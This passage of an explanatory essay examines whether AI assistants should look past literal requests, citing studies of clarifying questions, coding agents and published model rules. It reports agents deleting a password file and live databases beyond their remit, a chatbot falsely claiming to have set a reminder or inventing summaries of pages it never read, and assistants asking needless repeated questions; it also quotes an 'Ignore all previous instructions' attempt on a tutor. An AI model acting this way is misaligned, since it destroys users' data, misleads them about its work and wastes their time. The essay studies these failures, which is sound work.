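Merely telling the original model to ask questions slowed people down. They took 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the instructed one, which implies that the instructed one took about 6% longer than the original. One person complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model had the same problem to a lesser degree, and one user had to repeat information they had already given. Other users valued its questions for raising things they had not considered.

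The study's conditions favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants started with only a rough idea of what to write and had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could take a quick draft and leave. A clerk who just wants a formula would have had less patience for questions.

The trained model also asked more clarifying questions on a test it had not trained for, which mixed clear and ambiguous questions about a passage. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, then out of 100 questions the trained model would ask for clarification on about 5 of the 10 ambiguous ones and 25 of the 90 clear ones, while GPT-4o would do so on about 2 and 4. Five in six of the trained model's requests would be unnecessary, so asking this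 often would be worthwhile only if wrong guesses were far worse for the user than interruptions.

### Coding agents with missing instructions

Programmers now give agents jobs that involve many decisions, and they rarely spell out every decision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 of these sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the work turned out to need.

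*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much asking questions helps agents solve programming problems. GPT-4o shortened the descriptions of 500 well-described problems, removing much of the detail. Agents either worked from the short version alone or could also question a simulated user who had the full description. Access to the user raised success rates by up to 74%. With that access, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given full descriptions, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

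The agents hardly ever asked questions unless their instructions mentioned it, so in one experiment the researchers required them to ask. In another, the researchers mixed full and shortened descriptions and let the agents decide whether to ask.

| Model | What its instructions said | Asked when nothing was missing | Did not ask when details were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | It could ask if anything was unclear | 8% | 44% |
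| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking was critical to success | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | It could ask if anything was unclear | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Asking was critical to success | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asking was critical to success | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate in both respects. It made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more often, both when it needed to and when it didn't, and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder.

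The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about how the program should behave. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six but learned only slightly more, because the code already answered some of them. DeepSeek-v2 often asked for technical details that the user didn't know. Even with good questions, Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could ask (about 75) than when it could not (about 65). The simulated user answered patiently every time, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues could not measure how many questions a busy programmer would tolerate.

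Agents do worse when they start with an incomplete request, even if the user supplies the rest later. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user gives the agent incomplete instructions, inspects its work and gradually reveals the remaining requirements. The strongest models solved roughly half as many problems this way as they did with complete instructions from the start.

#### When the user doesn't know what is missing

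Asking the user a question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks around this problem. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, but an agent could find it by reading the records.

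Each task has five requirements, and an agent succeeds only if its work meets all of them. The first request covers at most two. Liu and colleagues gave agents this partial request and told them to treat it either as complete or as evidence of what the project needs. They also tested agents with a full specification.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6-Sol | MiMo-v2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Partial request, treated as complete | 3.1% | 10.9% |
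| Partial request, treated as evidence | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| Full specification | 64.1% | 81.3% |

*Success rates at the first attempt.*

Treating the request as evidence helped all eight stronger models meet more of the requirements, but each model's success rate was still at least 53 points lower than with a full specification. Having the agent write a plan before starting did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

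The researchers examined 100 failed attempts. In 72, the agent mishandled evidence about what the project needed. In 21, the agent's own test showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. These agents looked beyond the request but didn't make good use of what they found.

Neither the shop owner nor the secretary knows what to ask for. The secretary's formula works without the merge, but the owner's stated task cannot succeed unless the agent supplies what the request left out. The scores also count only the requirements an agent meets, so they don't show whether agents that treated the request as evidence made more unwanted changes.

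### Offers, rough drafts and check-ins

Software that offers help unasked has a poor reputation, largely because of Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated character introduced in Office 97 and best known as a paperclip. When someone began typing a letter, a message appeared saying that they seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Many users found the assistant intrusive, and Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001.

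The paperclip interrupted people during tasks they often knew how to do. An offer to merge the secretary's lists would come at the end of a requested reply and reveal an ability the secretary didn't know the assistant had. The paperclip's failure is therefore better evidence against bad timing and obvious suggestions than against offers in general.

People who give AI long jobs say they want it to contribute more at the start. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 designers, researchers and software engineers to describe a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI with the latest models. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

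The extra words mostly limited what the AI could do. Participants listed the outputs it had to produce and the sources it should use, and several set points at which it had to stop and report. One expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead". Another worried that an AI told to use a database would choose something powerful and hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise the project needed something simple. The same participant wanted an AI that would stop and ask what he really wanted.

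These people's doubts about AI made their requests longer and stricter, but not smaller. They trusted it to do months of work, but not to decide which work to do. The secretary, by contrast, doesn't know the assistant can make a clean list, but would probably trust its judgement about what one should look like.

Petridis and colleagues propose three ways for an AI to involve the user without a long list of questions. For a literature review, they would work as follows:

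- A rough draft shows the user part of the result early, such as a list of themes or one finished paragraph, so that they can react to it.
- A test run takes a handful of papers through every stage, which might reveal that the AI cannot open an important archive.
- A check-in happens at a milestone or when the AI meets a doubtful case, such as whether to include unpublished papers. While it waits, the AI could prepare a version with those papers and one without.

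A rough draft goes further than an offer because the assistant has already done part of the larger task, but the user can still reject it before anything changes. The secretary's assistant could reply with the formula and the first ten rows of a merged list. The secretary would see what a merge looks like and could point out that two members share a name.

No AI carried out these projects, so the study shows what participants wanted rather than what would have worked. All 16 participants came from the researchers' own institution and were experienced users of AI, and some treated its time as free. Participants also wanted check-ins without constant management. Someone who asks for daily reports when planning a project may not read them in the third week, and users in Wu and colleagues' study complained about repeated questions within a single session.

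### Agents that do more than the user asked

When an agent can delete files, a wrong guess about the user's goal can do lasting harm. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless requests, such as tidying a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one, named ".env.old", held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agent products deleted the password file.

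Qu and colleagues call such actions "overeager". If $A$ is the set of actions that the request permits, openly or by implication, then an action $a$ is overeager when

$$a \notin A \quad\text{and}\quad \big(a \text{ changes something, or } a \text{ reads something sensitive}\big).$$

This describes overreach in terms an outside observer could record. It doesn't depend on whether the agent finished the job, since an agent can tidy the folder perfectly and still destroy the passwords.

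The researchers ran 500 scenarios on several combinations of agent product and underlying model. The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models they tested in every product.

| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
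| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in one product and 1.1% in another. OpenHands, the product with the lowest rates of overreach, asks the user before it continues, while the other three are more permissive by default. Asking did not obviously stop OpenHands from finishing tasks, but the researchers left out its runs that timed out, which may make its figures look better than they should.

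These rates don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. The researchers kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more harm than a careful one, and they ran the agents without the permission checks that can block an action. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had marked as overeager were not. All of these errors were in one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for scenarios likely to provoke such behaviour, reports a higher overall rate of 19.5%. In one of its examples, all four agents tested exposed live passwords when asked to migrate a database.

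#### Stating what the agent may touch

Users can reduce overreach by setting limits. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, removing the passage raised the overreach rate from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller in a larger and more varied set of scenarios, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6, so how much an explicit limit helps may depend heavily on the situation.

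Low expectations can make this problem worse, because users who underestimate an assistant may leave out limits that would protect their files, as well as asking for too little. A secretary who believes that the assistant only writes text has no reason to add "Don't change the original file." An assistant therefore can't treat the absence of a prohibition as permission, especially when the user seems to underestimate what it can do.

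#### Two deleted databases

Qu and colleagues cite two incidents outside the laboratory. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds and runs programs for users, destroyed more than 1,200 records while working on a deployment. In 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS during a migration. Jer Crane, who reported the incident, said the deletion took nine seconds. The agent didn't need a person to confirm the deletion, and it also erased the backups, which were stored in the same place.

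Two incidents can't show how common such accidents are, but they show how much damage one action can do. Merging any number of mailing lists correctly would not make up for the loss of PocketOS's database. A backup stored elsewhere would have limited the harm to an interruption, but deleting the database would still have been overreach.

### Mistakes that leave a record and mistakes that don't

A user has a reason to complain if an assistant changes something they wanted to keep, and PocketOS noticed that its database was missing. The secretary would not notice that the assistant could have merged the list, so a conversation that gives a correct formula to someone who would have preferred a merged list ends politely and looks like a success.

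Baumann and colleagues found that people using Claude Code, a coding agent, interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns and pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. Pushback included corrections, rejections and reports that something had failed, which means much of it concerned bad or incomplete work rather than unwanted extras. These categories would not include users who were satisfied with a small result because they didn't know a larger one was possible.

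The same gap affects the tests. RIFTS includes conversations in which the user did not correct, clarify or follow up, and treats them as cases where the assistant had no need to ask. If the secretary takes the formula and leaves, the conversation would be one of these cases, and a model that offered the merge could lose marks. Liu and colleagues' finding that 56% of first instructions were incomplete also counts only instructions whose missing requirement came to light later in the session, so it leaves out any gaps that nobody noticed.

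Developers who judge an assistant by users' corrections could therefore make it too literal. *SWE-Together* (2026), which recreates real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that agents that performed better needed far fewer corrections. The finding supports using corrections as a reasonable guide when the user has a clear goal and can tell whether the agent has met it, as in these sessions, but not for requests like the secretary's.

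Suppose 1,000 people ask for the formula, and half of them would prefer a merged list. An assistant that always gives the formula leaves 500 people with less than they wanted, and gets no complaints. One that always merges the lists in the original file leaves 500 people with a change they didn't want, and if 60% of them object, it gets 300 complaints. Both assistants gave 500 people the wrong thing, but a developer who counts complaints would conclude that the literal assistant never makes this mistake. The literal assistant may still be better, because an altered file can do more harm than a missed merge, but the developer can't establish that from complaints alone.

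Users also don't complain about overreach they don't notice. An agent may read a password file and finish the job without the user finding out. If a merge drops one of two members with the same name, the user might not notice until that member stops getting letters. Qu and colleagues had to record the agents' commands and internal actions, and compare the files before and after each run, to find all the overreach they counted. Complaint counts therefore miss some unwanted actions and nearly all unmet larger goals.

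The developer would learn more if the assistant made offers. If it gave all 1,000 people the formula and offered to merge their lists, and 450 accepted, the developer would know that many people who asked for a formula were willing to have the whole job done. The developer could not have learned this from the literal assistant's log.

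## Whether an assistant should look past the request

Counting how many people accept an assistant's offers isn't enough to decide whether it should look past what they ask for. If 450 of 1,000 people accept an offer to merge their lists, the other 550 have read a sentence they didn't need, and some of the 450 may have said yes only because the assistant offered. The decision also depends on what a helper owes the person it is helping, and the companies that make assistants have published rules about this.

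### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026 around five values. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company treats one of them, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now take more consequential actions and so need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive".

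A passage of OpenAI's new Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against both following instructions too literally and guessing too freely at what the user wants. A model that only follows instructions literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases the user did not anticipate. The opposite error is to replace the user's judgment with the model's own, which happens when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to mention these when appropriate. If someone might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might. But it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make.

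In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) set detailed rules about acting unasked. The assistant had to consider the intent behind an instruction, but could pursue only goals that the instructions stated or logically required. An assistant helping someone through a dispute with a colleague could suggest what to say, but could not message the colleague. For longer tasks, the assistant and the user had to share an understanding of which smaller goals it could pursue, what it could spend or access, and when it had to stop and ask. The assistant could not go beyond those limits even if that seemed to be in the user's best interest. If a broader task would substantially improve the result, the assistant had to offer to do it and get the user's approval first.

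Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. One exception is that OpenAI now lets users override the rule about limiting side effects, such as deleted files or sent emails.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model. It says Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", attend to underlying goals and unstated standards, and respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It also lists, as one habit of a good professional, staying within the scope of what people have asked for and authorised.

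The two companies therefore agree on much. Mowshowitz thinks they differ mainly in method, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. A firm rule about scope should make a model easier to predict, while good judgment should help it in situations that no rule covers.

Either set of rules could fail to help the club secretary. A model that interprets the request for a formula perfectly will supply one, because that is what the secretary means. The most relevant instruction in the new Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is to check with the user when there is a new opportunity they might want. A merge the secretary didn't know about would fit that description. OpenAI also added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But none of the rules described here covers the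 possibility that a small request may reflect low expectations. OpenAI's 2025 version had the assistant assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person, which is different from assuming that they know what an average user knows about the assistant.

Published rules also describe only what a company is aiming for. Constantin reports that OpenAI has admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The coding agents that deleted password files went well beyond any reasonable reading of "tidy this folder".

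### What the user would want if they knew more

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things that an AI system could follow. They include a person's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want) and their informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and well informed). These give different results for the mailing lists:

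| What the assistant follows | The secretary | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A formula that marks duplicate names | The same |
| Intentions | A formula that works in their own spreadsheet, even if some names have stray spaces | The same |
| Revealed preferences | More formulas, if that is what they have always asked for | The same |
| Informed preferences | One merged list | A formula |

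The secretary and the clerk differ only in their informed preferences. An assistant that follows their intentions instead of their instructions will give both of them a better formula, but this will never lead it to the merge. When developers say that a model should understand what people mean, they may be describing this smaller improvement.

An assistant that acts on informed preferences has to guess what someone would want if they knew more, and it could use such a guess to justify almost anything. But the secretary lacks only one fact, that a merge is possible, and the assistant can supply it in a sentence. The secretary can then state an informed preference, and the assistant doesn't have to guess. The guess is much harder to defend when the missing knowledge is about the user's own life, as when an assistant concludes that someone who asks for a faster commute would be happier in another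 job.

#### Who loses from a literal reply

Suppose two secretaries both want a merged list, but only one knows the assistant can make it. On the ten-point scale for the mailing-list payoffs, the informed secretary scores 10 with a literal assistant and the other scores 3. Their goal and assistant are the same, so the difference comes entirely from what each has happened to hear about the product. With an assistant that also offers to make the merged list, they score 10 and 9, though people like the clerk score slightly lower than they would with a literal assistant.

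The best argument for looking past a request is that a literal assistant gives the most help to people who already know what it can do, even though nobody intends to favour them. People choose their goals, but their requests also depend on what they believe the assistant can do, and they may have picked up that belief by chance, for example from a colleague who last tried a chatbot in 2023.

The argument supports telling people more, but it doesn't necessarily justify doing things they didn't ask for. Users who underestimate an assistant are the least likely to have protected their files against it, so they may suffer most if it merges the lists without being asked and makes a mistake.

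Information doesn't always help the worst-off most. In the startup experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning, learning how other companies used AI raised revenue most among the most successful startups. An assistant's offers could have a similar effect if confident users accept them and hesitant ones don't. That would be a reason to make offers easy to understand and accept, but withholding them wouldn't help the hesitant users.

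Basing an assistant's offers on the task is fairer than basing them on how experienced the person seems, because anyone who asks how to find duplicates might have a use for a merged list. Making offers only to people who seem inexperienced might spare experts, but the assistant would have to judge people by their spelling or phrasing, and would often be wrong. A retired judge may write beautifully and know nothing about AI, while a programmer in a hurry may type "formula dupes names".

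### Helping people form their goals

In *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for looking past the request. They argue that people often turn to an AI before they know what they want, and that the AI commits too early to one reading of the prompt. They call this a "Fantasia interaction", after the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room.

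Jo and colleagues blame both users and the way assistants are built and sold. Users prefer a quick result to careful planning, have trouble putting what they know into words, and have incomplete ideas of how AI can help. Some of them underestimate it, since people may fall back on familiar commands when the range of possible help is large. Standard training rewards a model for a good single reply, as though the user's intention were already complete. An empty text box and a flat subscription encourage people to send prompts quickly, because each extra one feels free.

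Jo and colleagues describe three ways in which the result can go wrong:

- Premature execution means carrying out a request before the user has worked out what they want. Someone who asks for a personal statement may spend longer repairing the draft than they would have spent thinking first.
- False satisfaction means that the user leaves happy but worse off in the long run. Someone who is burnt out may ask for productivity tips, feel better for a day and then need more tips.
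- Anchoring means that the first output limits what the user goes on to consider. An applicant may keep revising the AI's first draft and never think of a different story to tell.

The proposed assistant would choose at each turn whether to suggest other kinds of help, ask for missing information, help the user work out their goal, or produce the answer. The secretary needs it to suggest other kinds of help. Their goal is settled and easy to describe, so a conversation about what they want from a mailing list would waste their time.

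Their other examples show that looking past a request can mean giving people less than they asked for. When a student asks for the answers to a problem set, Jo and colleagues would rather the AI help with the concepts the student is missing. The student already knows that the AI can produce the answers. An AI that always looked past the request would therefore do more than the secretary asked and less than the student asked, and the student may not welcome that.

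Jo and colleagues accept that a prompt is a very weak guide to someone's state of mind. An assistant that treats every request for productivity tips as a sign of burnout will mostly be wrong, and its questions will slow down people who have already thought things through. They want the assistant to add friction only when a request needs it, but it has to identify those requests from the same weak evidence. Their paper is mainly an argument, and it does not show that users are better off with the assistant they propose. They did test two existing training methods, including Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM, on realistic scenarios and found that both concentrated on asking what the user meant.

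False satisfaction would be especially hard to measure. Researchers would need to know how the user's life would have gone after a different reply. The secretary's case is easier to test, because the secretary can look at a merged list and decide whether it is better than a formula.

Anchoring is also a problem for assistants that make suggestions. If someone says "I ought to do something about these lists" and the assistant shows ten rows of a merged list, the person may decide to merge them without considering whether the club needs two separate lists. The risk is smaller for the secretary, who wanted a merged list before the conversation began.

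### The user's authority over their own task

People are entitled to do their own work in their own way, even if it takes longer. A secretary who knows the members may want to check every duplicate personally, and shouldn't have to justify that to software. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives human autonomy as a reason for having models follow instructions within a set order of authority, even when some people would disagree with the result.

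But people can exercise authority only over options they know about. The secretary never decided against a merge, so an assistant that gives them only the formula isn't respecting a decision about merging. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's idea of supporting human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose as well as to act. On that view, telling the secretary about the merge gives them more control over the task, while merging the lists unasked gives them less.

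Once the secretary has declined, the assistant has much less reason to raise the merge again. It has already supplied the missing fact, and a second offer would only pressure someone who has made a choice.

#### Learning

Some people ask for a small thing because they want to do the rest themselves, and people lose most skills if someone else always does the work for them. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether a person would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude, since some people who ask for code want to learn programming and others don't.

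Sometimes another person has authority over how a user learns. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer has told the assistant to act as a mathematics tutor and give hints instead of solutions. When a student of about 14 types "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the answer, the assistant should keep giving hints. The school or company behind the tutor made that choice openly, and a teacher can see and change it. An assistant that decides by itself to withhold answers from an adult has no such authority, even if the adult would learn more that way.

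#### Privacy

An assistant can better guess someone's goal if it knows more about them. In old conversations, the secretary might have mentioned two lists, a mailing in March, and a complaint from a member who got two letters. OpenAI added a section to the new Spec about using conversations and memories to understand what people want. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use this context without generalising too far from it, overriding the details of a request, or giving away private information.

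People may still dislike having an assistant piece together their plans, even if it does so accurately. This privacy concern is a reason for the assistant to describe what it can do instead of investigating the user. It doesn't need to know the secretary's plans to mention that it can merge lists. "I can also combine two files into one list without duplicates" is useful to anyone who has two lists and reveals nothing about the user. Asking "What is this for?", by contrast, invites the user to explain their business.

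### Who pays for a wrong guess

A helper who won't face the consequences of a mistake should leave risky decisions to the person who will. If a merge drops a member who then misses the annual meeting, the secretary has to apologise to them. The assistant doesn't attend the meeting, and the developer will never hear about the mistake.

In a 2025 example from OpenAI, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply proposes showing the list first and archiving the emails instead of deleting them, so that the user can recover any that matter. If an assistant should be this careful with a job the user requested, it should be at least as careful with one they didn't.

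Doing only what someone asks has risks too. A secretary who merges two membership lists by hand late at night can easily delete the wrong row. An assistant might make fewer mistakes, and it is fairer to compare its errors with the secretary's than with a perfect result. But a secretary who merges the lists knows that they deleted rows and roughly where to look if a member complains. If the assistant changed the file unasked, the secretary may not know there is anything to check.

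Looking past the request can also make an assistant less predictable. Suppose it replies to a user's requests for formulas with a formula on Monday, a merged file on Tuesday and a question on Wednesday, depending on its guess about the user. Each reply might be reasonable, but the user would never learn what to expect and would find it harder to form an accurate capability belief. In 2025, OpenAI gave predictability as one reason for writing down default behaviour instead of having the model work everything out from general principles.

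An assistant can look past a request in a predictable way. It could always do what the user asked first, then mention at most one larger task and wait for a reply. Users would soon recognise the pattern and could skip the suggestion if they were busy. Unpredictability is a much stronger objection when the assistant relies on its guess about the user to decide whether to change their files.

### Who gains from a larger task

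Developers can earn more when people ask for more. A customer who pays by the token pays more for a merge than for a formula, and a subscriber who gives an assistant long jobs may reach a usage limit and buy a more expensive plan. If the developer also trains the assistant to suggest larger tasks, users have reason to wonder whether the suggestions are meant to help them or to raise the developer's revenue.

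OpenAI's 2025 Spec barred the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling on OpenAI's behalf. In one example, a user on the free plan mostly wants coding hints and help with emails, and says money is tight. The assistant should explain that the free plan may be enough and not urge the user to upgrade. OpenAI also counted the time and money spent generating text as a possible side effect.

The ban covered OpenAI's own revenue, but businesses that built products on its models had more freedom. In another example, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to mention competitors unless a customer asks, and to steer the conversation back to Acme's products, and the assistant should comply. A customer who asks how to mend a kettle might therefore get instructions along with an offer to order a new one, which would look just like the secretary's helpful offer.

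Developers don't always profit from larger tasks. Under a flat subscription, each extra task uses the developer's computing power without bringing in more money, at least until the user upgrades. Such a developer might prefer short, literal replies, so commercial interest can also be a reason to distrust an assistant that never offers more than the user requested.

A user can judge an offer better if the assistant also mentions easier ways to reach the same goal. Most spreadsheet programs have a command that removes duplicate rows. If the assistant offers to merge the lists but also says where to find that command, the secretary can do the job without using the assistant again. An assistant designed to increase usage would have little reason to mention the command.

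### Four users

Neither the argument for looking past the request nor the argument for restraint is right for all four of the following users.

Someone teaching themselves to use spreadsheets might ask for a formula that marks duplicates. Giving them a merged list instead would take away the exercise. The assistant could still look past the request by offering to explain each part of the formula, which would teach them more than the formula alone. If they haven't said they are learning, the assistant can't know whether they would prefer the merged list or the explanation, so it could offer both in a sentence. Jo and colleagues' student, who wants only the answers, is a harder case. The assistant could provide the answers and offer to work through one problem, but it shouldn't pretend that it can't solve the problems.

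Suppose an employee asks for the same formula because their company forbids them to upload the file, which contains salaries. They may know exactly what the assistant can do. Offering "Attach both files and I'll merge them" wouldn't help this employee, and a less careful colleague might accept and break the rule. The assistant could instead offer instructions for merging the lists inside the company's own spreadsheet program, which would help the employee finish the job without showing anyone the salaries. If the assistant already has access to the employee's folders, it shouldn't open the file to find out whether the offer would be useful.

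Suppose a novice receives a hospital letter and asks an assistant what "stenosis" means. The literal answer is a narrowing, for example of a blood vessel or a heart valve. But the novice probably wants to know what the letter means for them, and may think of the assistant as a dictionary. The assistant could offer to go through the letter in plain language and help prepare questions for the doctor. It shouldn't launch into survival rates, because some people want to learn such things slowly, or from a doctor, or not at all.

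The offer lets the novice decide how much to hear. One exception is urgent information in text they have already shared, so if the pasted paragraph also tells them to stop taking a medicine on Thursday, the assistant should point that out. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, makes a related point about flattery when she says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling someone something hard to hear can be a form of care. The exception doesn't cover contacting the hospital for the novice, since that could reveal their worries to people they haven't chosen to tell.

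Suppose an expert asks a coding agent to change one line so that a program waits 60 seconds for a reply instead of 30. Experts usually know that the agent could do more, so the small request is good evidence that they want a small change, and a general offer to improve the file would be a nuisance. But if the agent sees that another file still cuts the connection after 30 seconds, which would make the new setting useless, it should make the requested change and mention the other file. It shouldn't edit that file too, because the expert would have to review a change they didn't expect, and another team may rely on the shorter limit.

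### What an offer settles

Many of the objections disappear when the assistant does what the user asked and only offers to do more. Each of the four users still has something to object to, but the stakes are lower:

| User | Still open to dispute when the assistant offers | Arises only when the assistant acts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Whether a ready-made result is a temptation they would rather avoid | The assistant does the work they wanted to practise |
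| Employee | Whether the offer encourages someone to share a forbidden file | The assistant reads or copies the salaries |
| Novice | How much unrequested medical information to bring up | The assistant contacts the hospital in their name |
| Expert | Whether the extra sentence is worth reading | The assistant makes changes they must find, check and perhaps undo |

The disputes about acting are mainly about authority. They remain even if the assistant guesses correctly, since the novice might have wanted to ring the hospital and still object to the assistant doing it. The disputes about offers are mostly about wording, timing and how often to interrupt, which developers can test on real users. The learner's temptation is harder to settle by testing, because someone who accepts a finished list every time may be pleased with it and also regret never learning to make one.

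An offer works only if the user actually decides whether to accept it. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking people to confirm too many trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. A secretary who has clicked "yes" twenty times in a morning may click it again without considering whether the assistant should replace the membership list. Assistants therefore need to limit small offers so that users pay attention to important ones.

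Users could also choose how much an assistant suggests, as OpenAI's defaults allow in principle. The expert can easily turn offers off by writing "Don't suggest extras." The secretary would find it harder to turn them on, because someone who thinks the assistant only writes text has no reason to ask what else it could do with their files. If offers are off until users request them, the people who would gain most from them are the least likely to do so.

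## How replies and interfaces correct or confirm what users believe

Users learn something about an assistant from every reply, whether or not it includes an offer. The club secretary who asks for a formula that marks duplicate names, and gets one that works, has no new reason to think the assistant can merge files. A user who asks a chatbot with no internet access to summarise a web page, and gets an invented summary, has no reason to doubt that it read the page. Both will probably make the same kind of request next time, although the secretary expects too little and the other user expects too much.

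### What a reply is evidence of

A reply is evidence about an ability only if having the ability changes how likely an assistant is to give that reply. Suppose the secretary thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant can merge files. An assistant that can only write text is just as likely to supply a working formula as one that can also merge files, so receiving the formula leaves the estimate at 30%.

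A literal reply could even lower the estimate. If the secretary expects an assistant that can merge files to mention this half the time, its silence suggests that it can't, and the estimate should fall to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.18.$$

An invented answer raises a user's estimate of what an assistant can do. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot can read web pages, and expects a chatbot without this ability to admit it 30% of the time and make up a summary the other 70%. One believable summary should then raise the estimate from 50% to 59%, and three should raise it to 74%. A user who doesn't allow for made-up summaries will be certain after the first.

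People follow this arithmetic only loosely. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that what participants had seen the AI do in one task affected what they expected of it in another, unrelated task, and that those who expected more of it also handed it more work. A good formula might therefore improve the secretary's general opinion of the assistant, even though it is no evidence of the assistant's skill with files.

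### Requests for abilities a chatbot lacked

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, by Gabrielle O'Brien and colleagues, looks for requests in the WildChat records that the chatbot could not fulfil. The chatbot's public settings show which abilities it lacked. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, exchanged only text, and could not access the web, run code or remember earlier conversations.

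The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models flagged those in which a user seemed to assume the assistant had an ability it lacked, and the researchers reviewed each one. After they removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 contained at least one request that seemed to rely on such an assumption.

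| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Example of a request | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Read web pages and other online material | Consult a documentation page before writing code | 221 |
| Work as a calculator | Evaluate an integral | 85 |
| Run code | Run a program and test whether it works | 84 |
| Produce images, sound or other non-text output | Draw a mathematical function | 62 |
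| Remember earlier conversations | Repeat an instruction from a previous session | 8 |
| Act on the user's own computer | Copy code to the clipboard | 7 |
| Know about recent software | Update a program for the latest version of a library | 6 |
| Clear the conversation on command | Type only "clear" | 5 |

*A few conversations count in more than one row.*

The chatbot's replies were of five kinds, and some conversations contained several:

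- It refused, for example by saying that it could not browse the internet. Some users then pasted in the text they had wanted it to read.
- It answered with a qualification. A program for collecting data from a website might come with a note that the site's structure could differ.
- It did a different task, such as writing a Python program that would draw a picture when the user had asked for the picture.
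- It pretended to comply. One user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one.
- It attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. In one physics problem it calculated the Earth's temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and the user went on to the next problem.

The chatbot seldom stated its limits. O'Brien and colleagues searched automatically for phrases such as "I cannot" and found a refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The search missed gentler admissions, so the true share may be higher. The chatbot refused in 62.9% of conversations about images and other non-text output, but in only 25.3% of those about web access. A text-only system can easily describe a page it has never read, but a missing picture is obvious.

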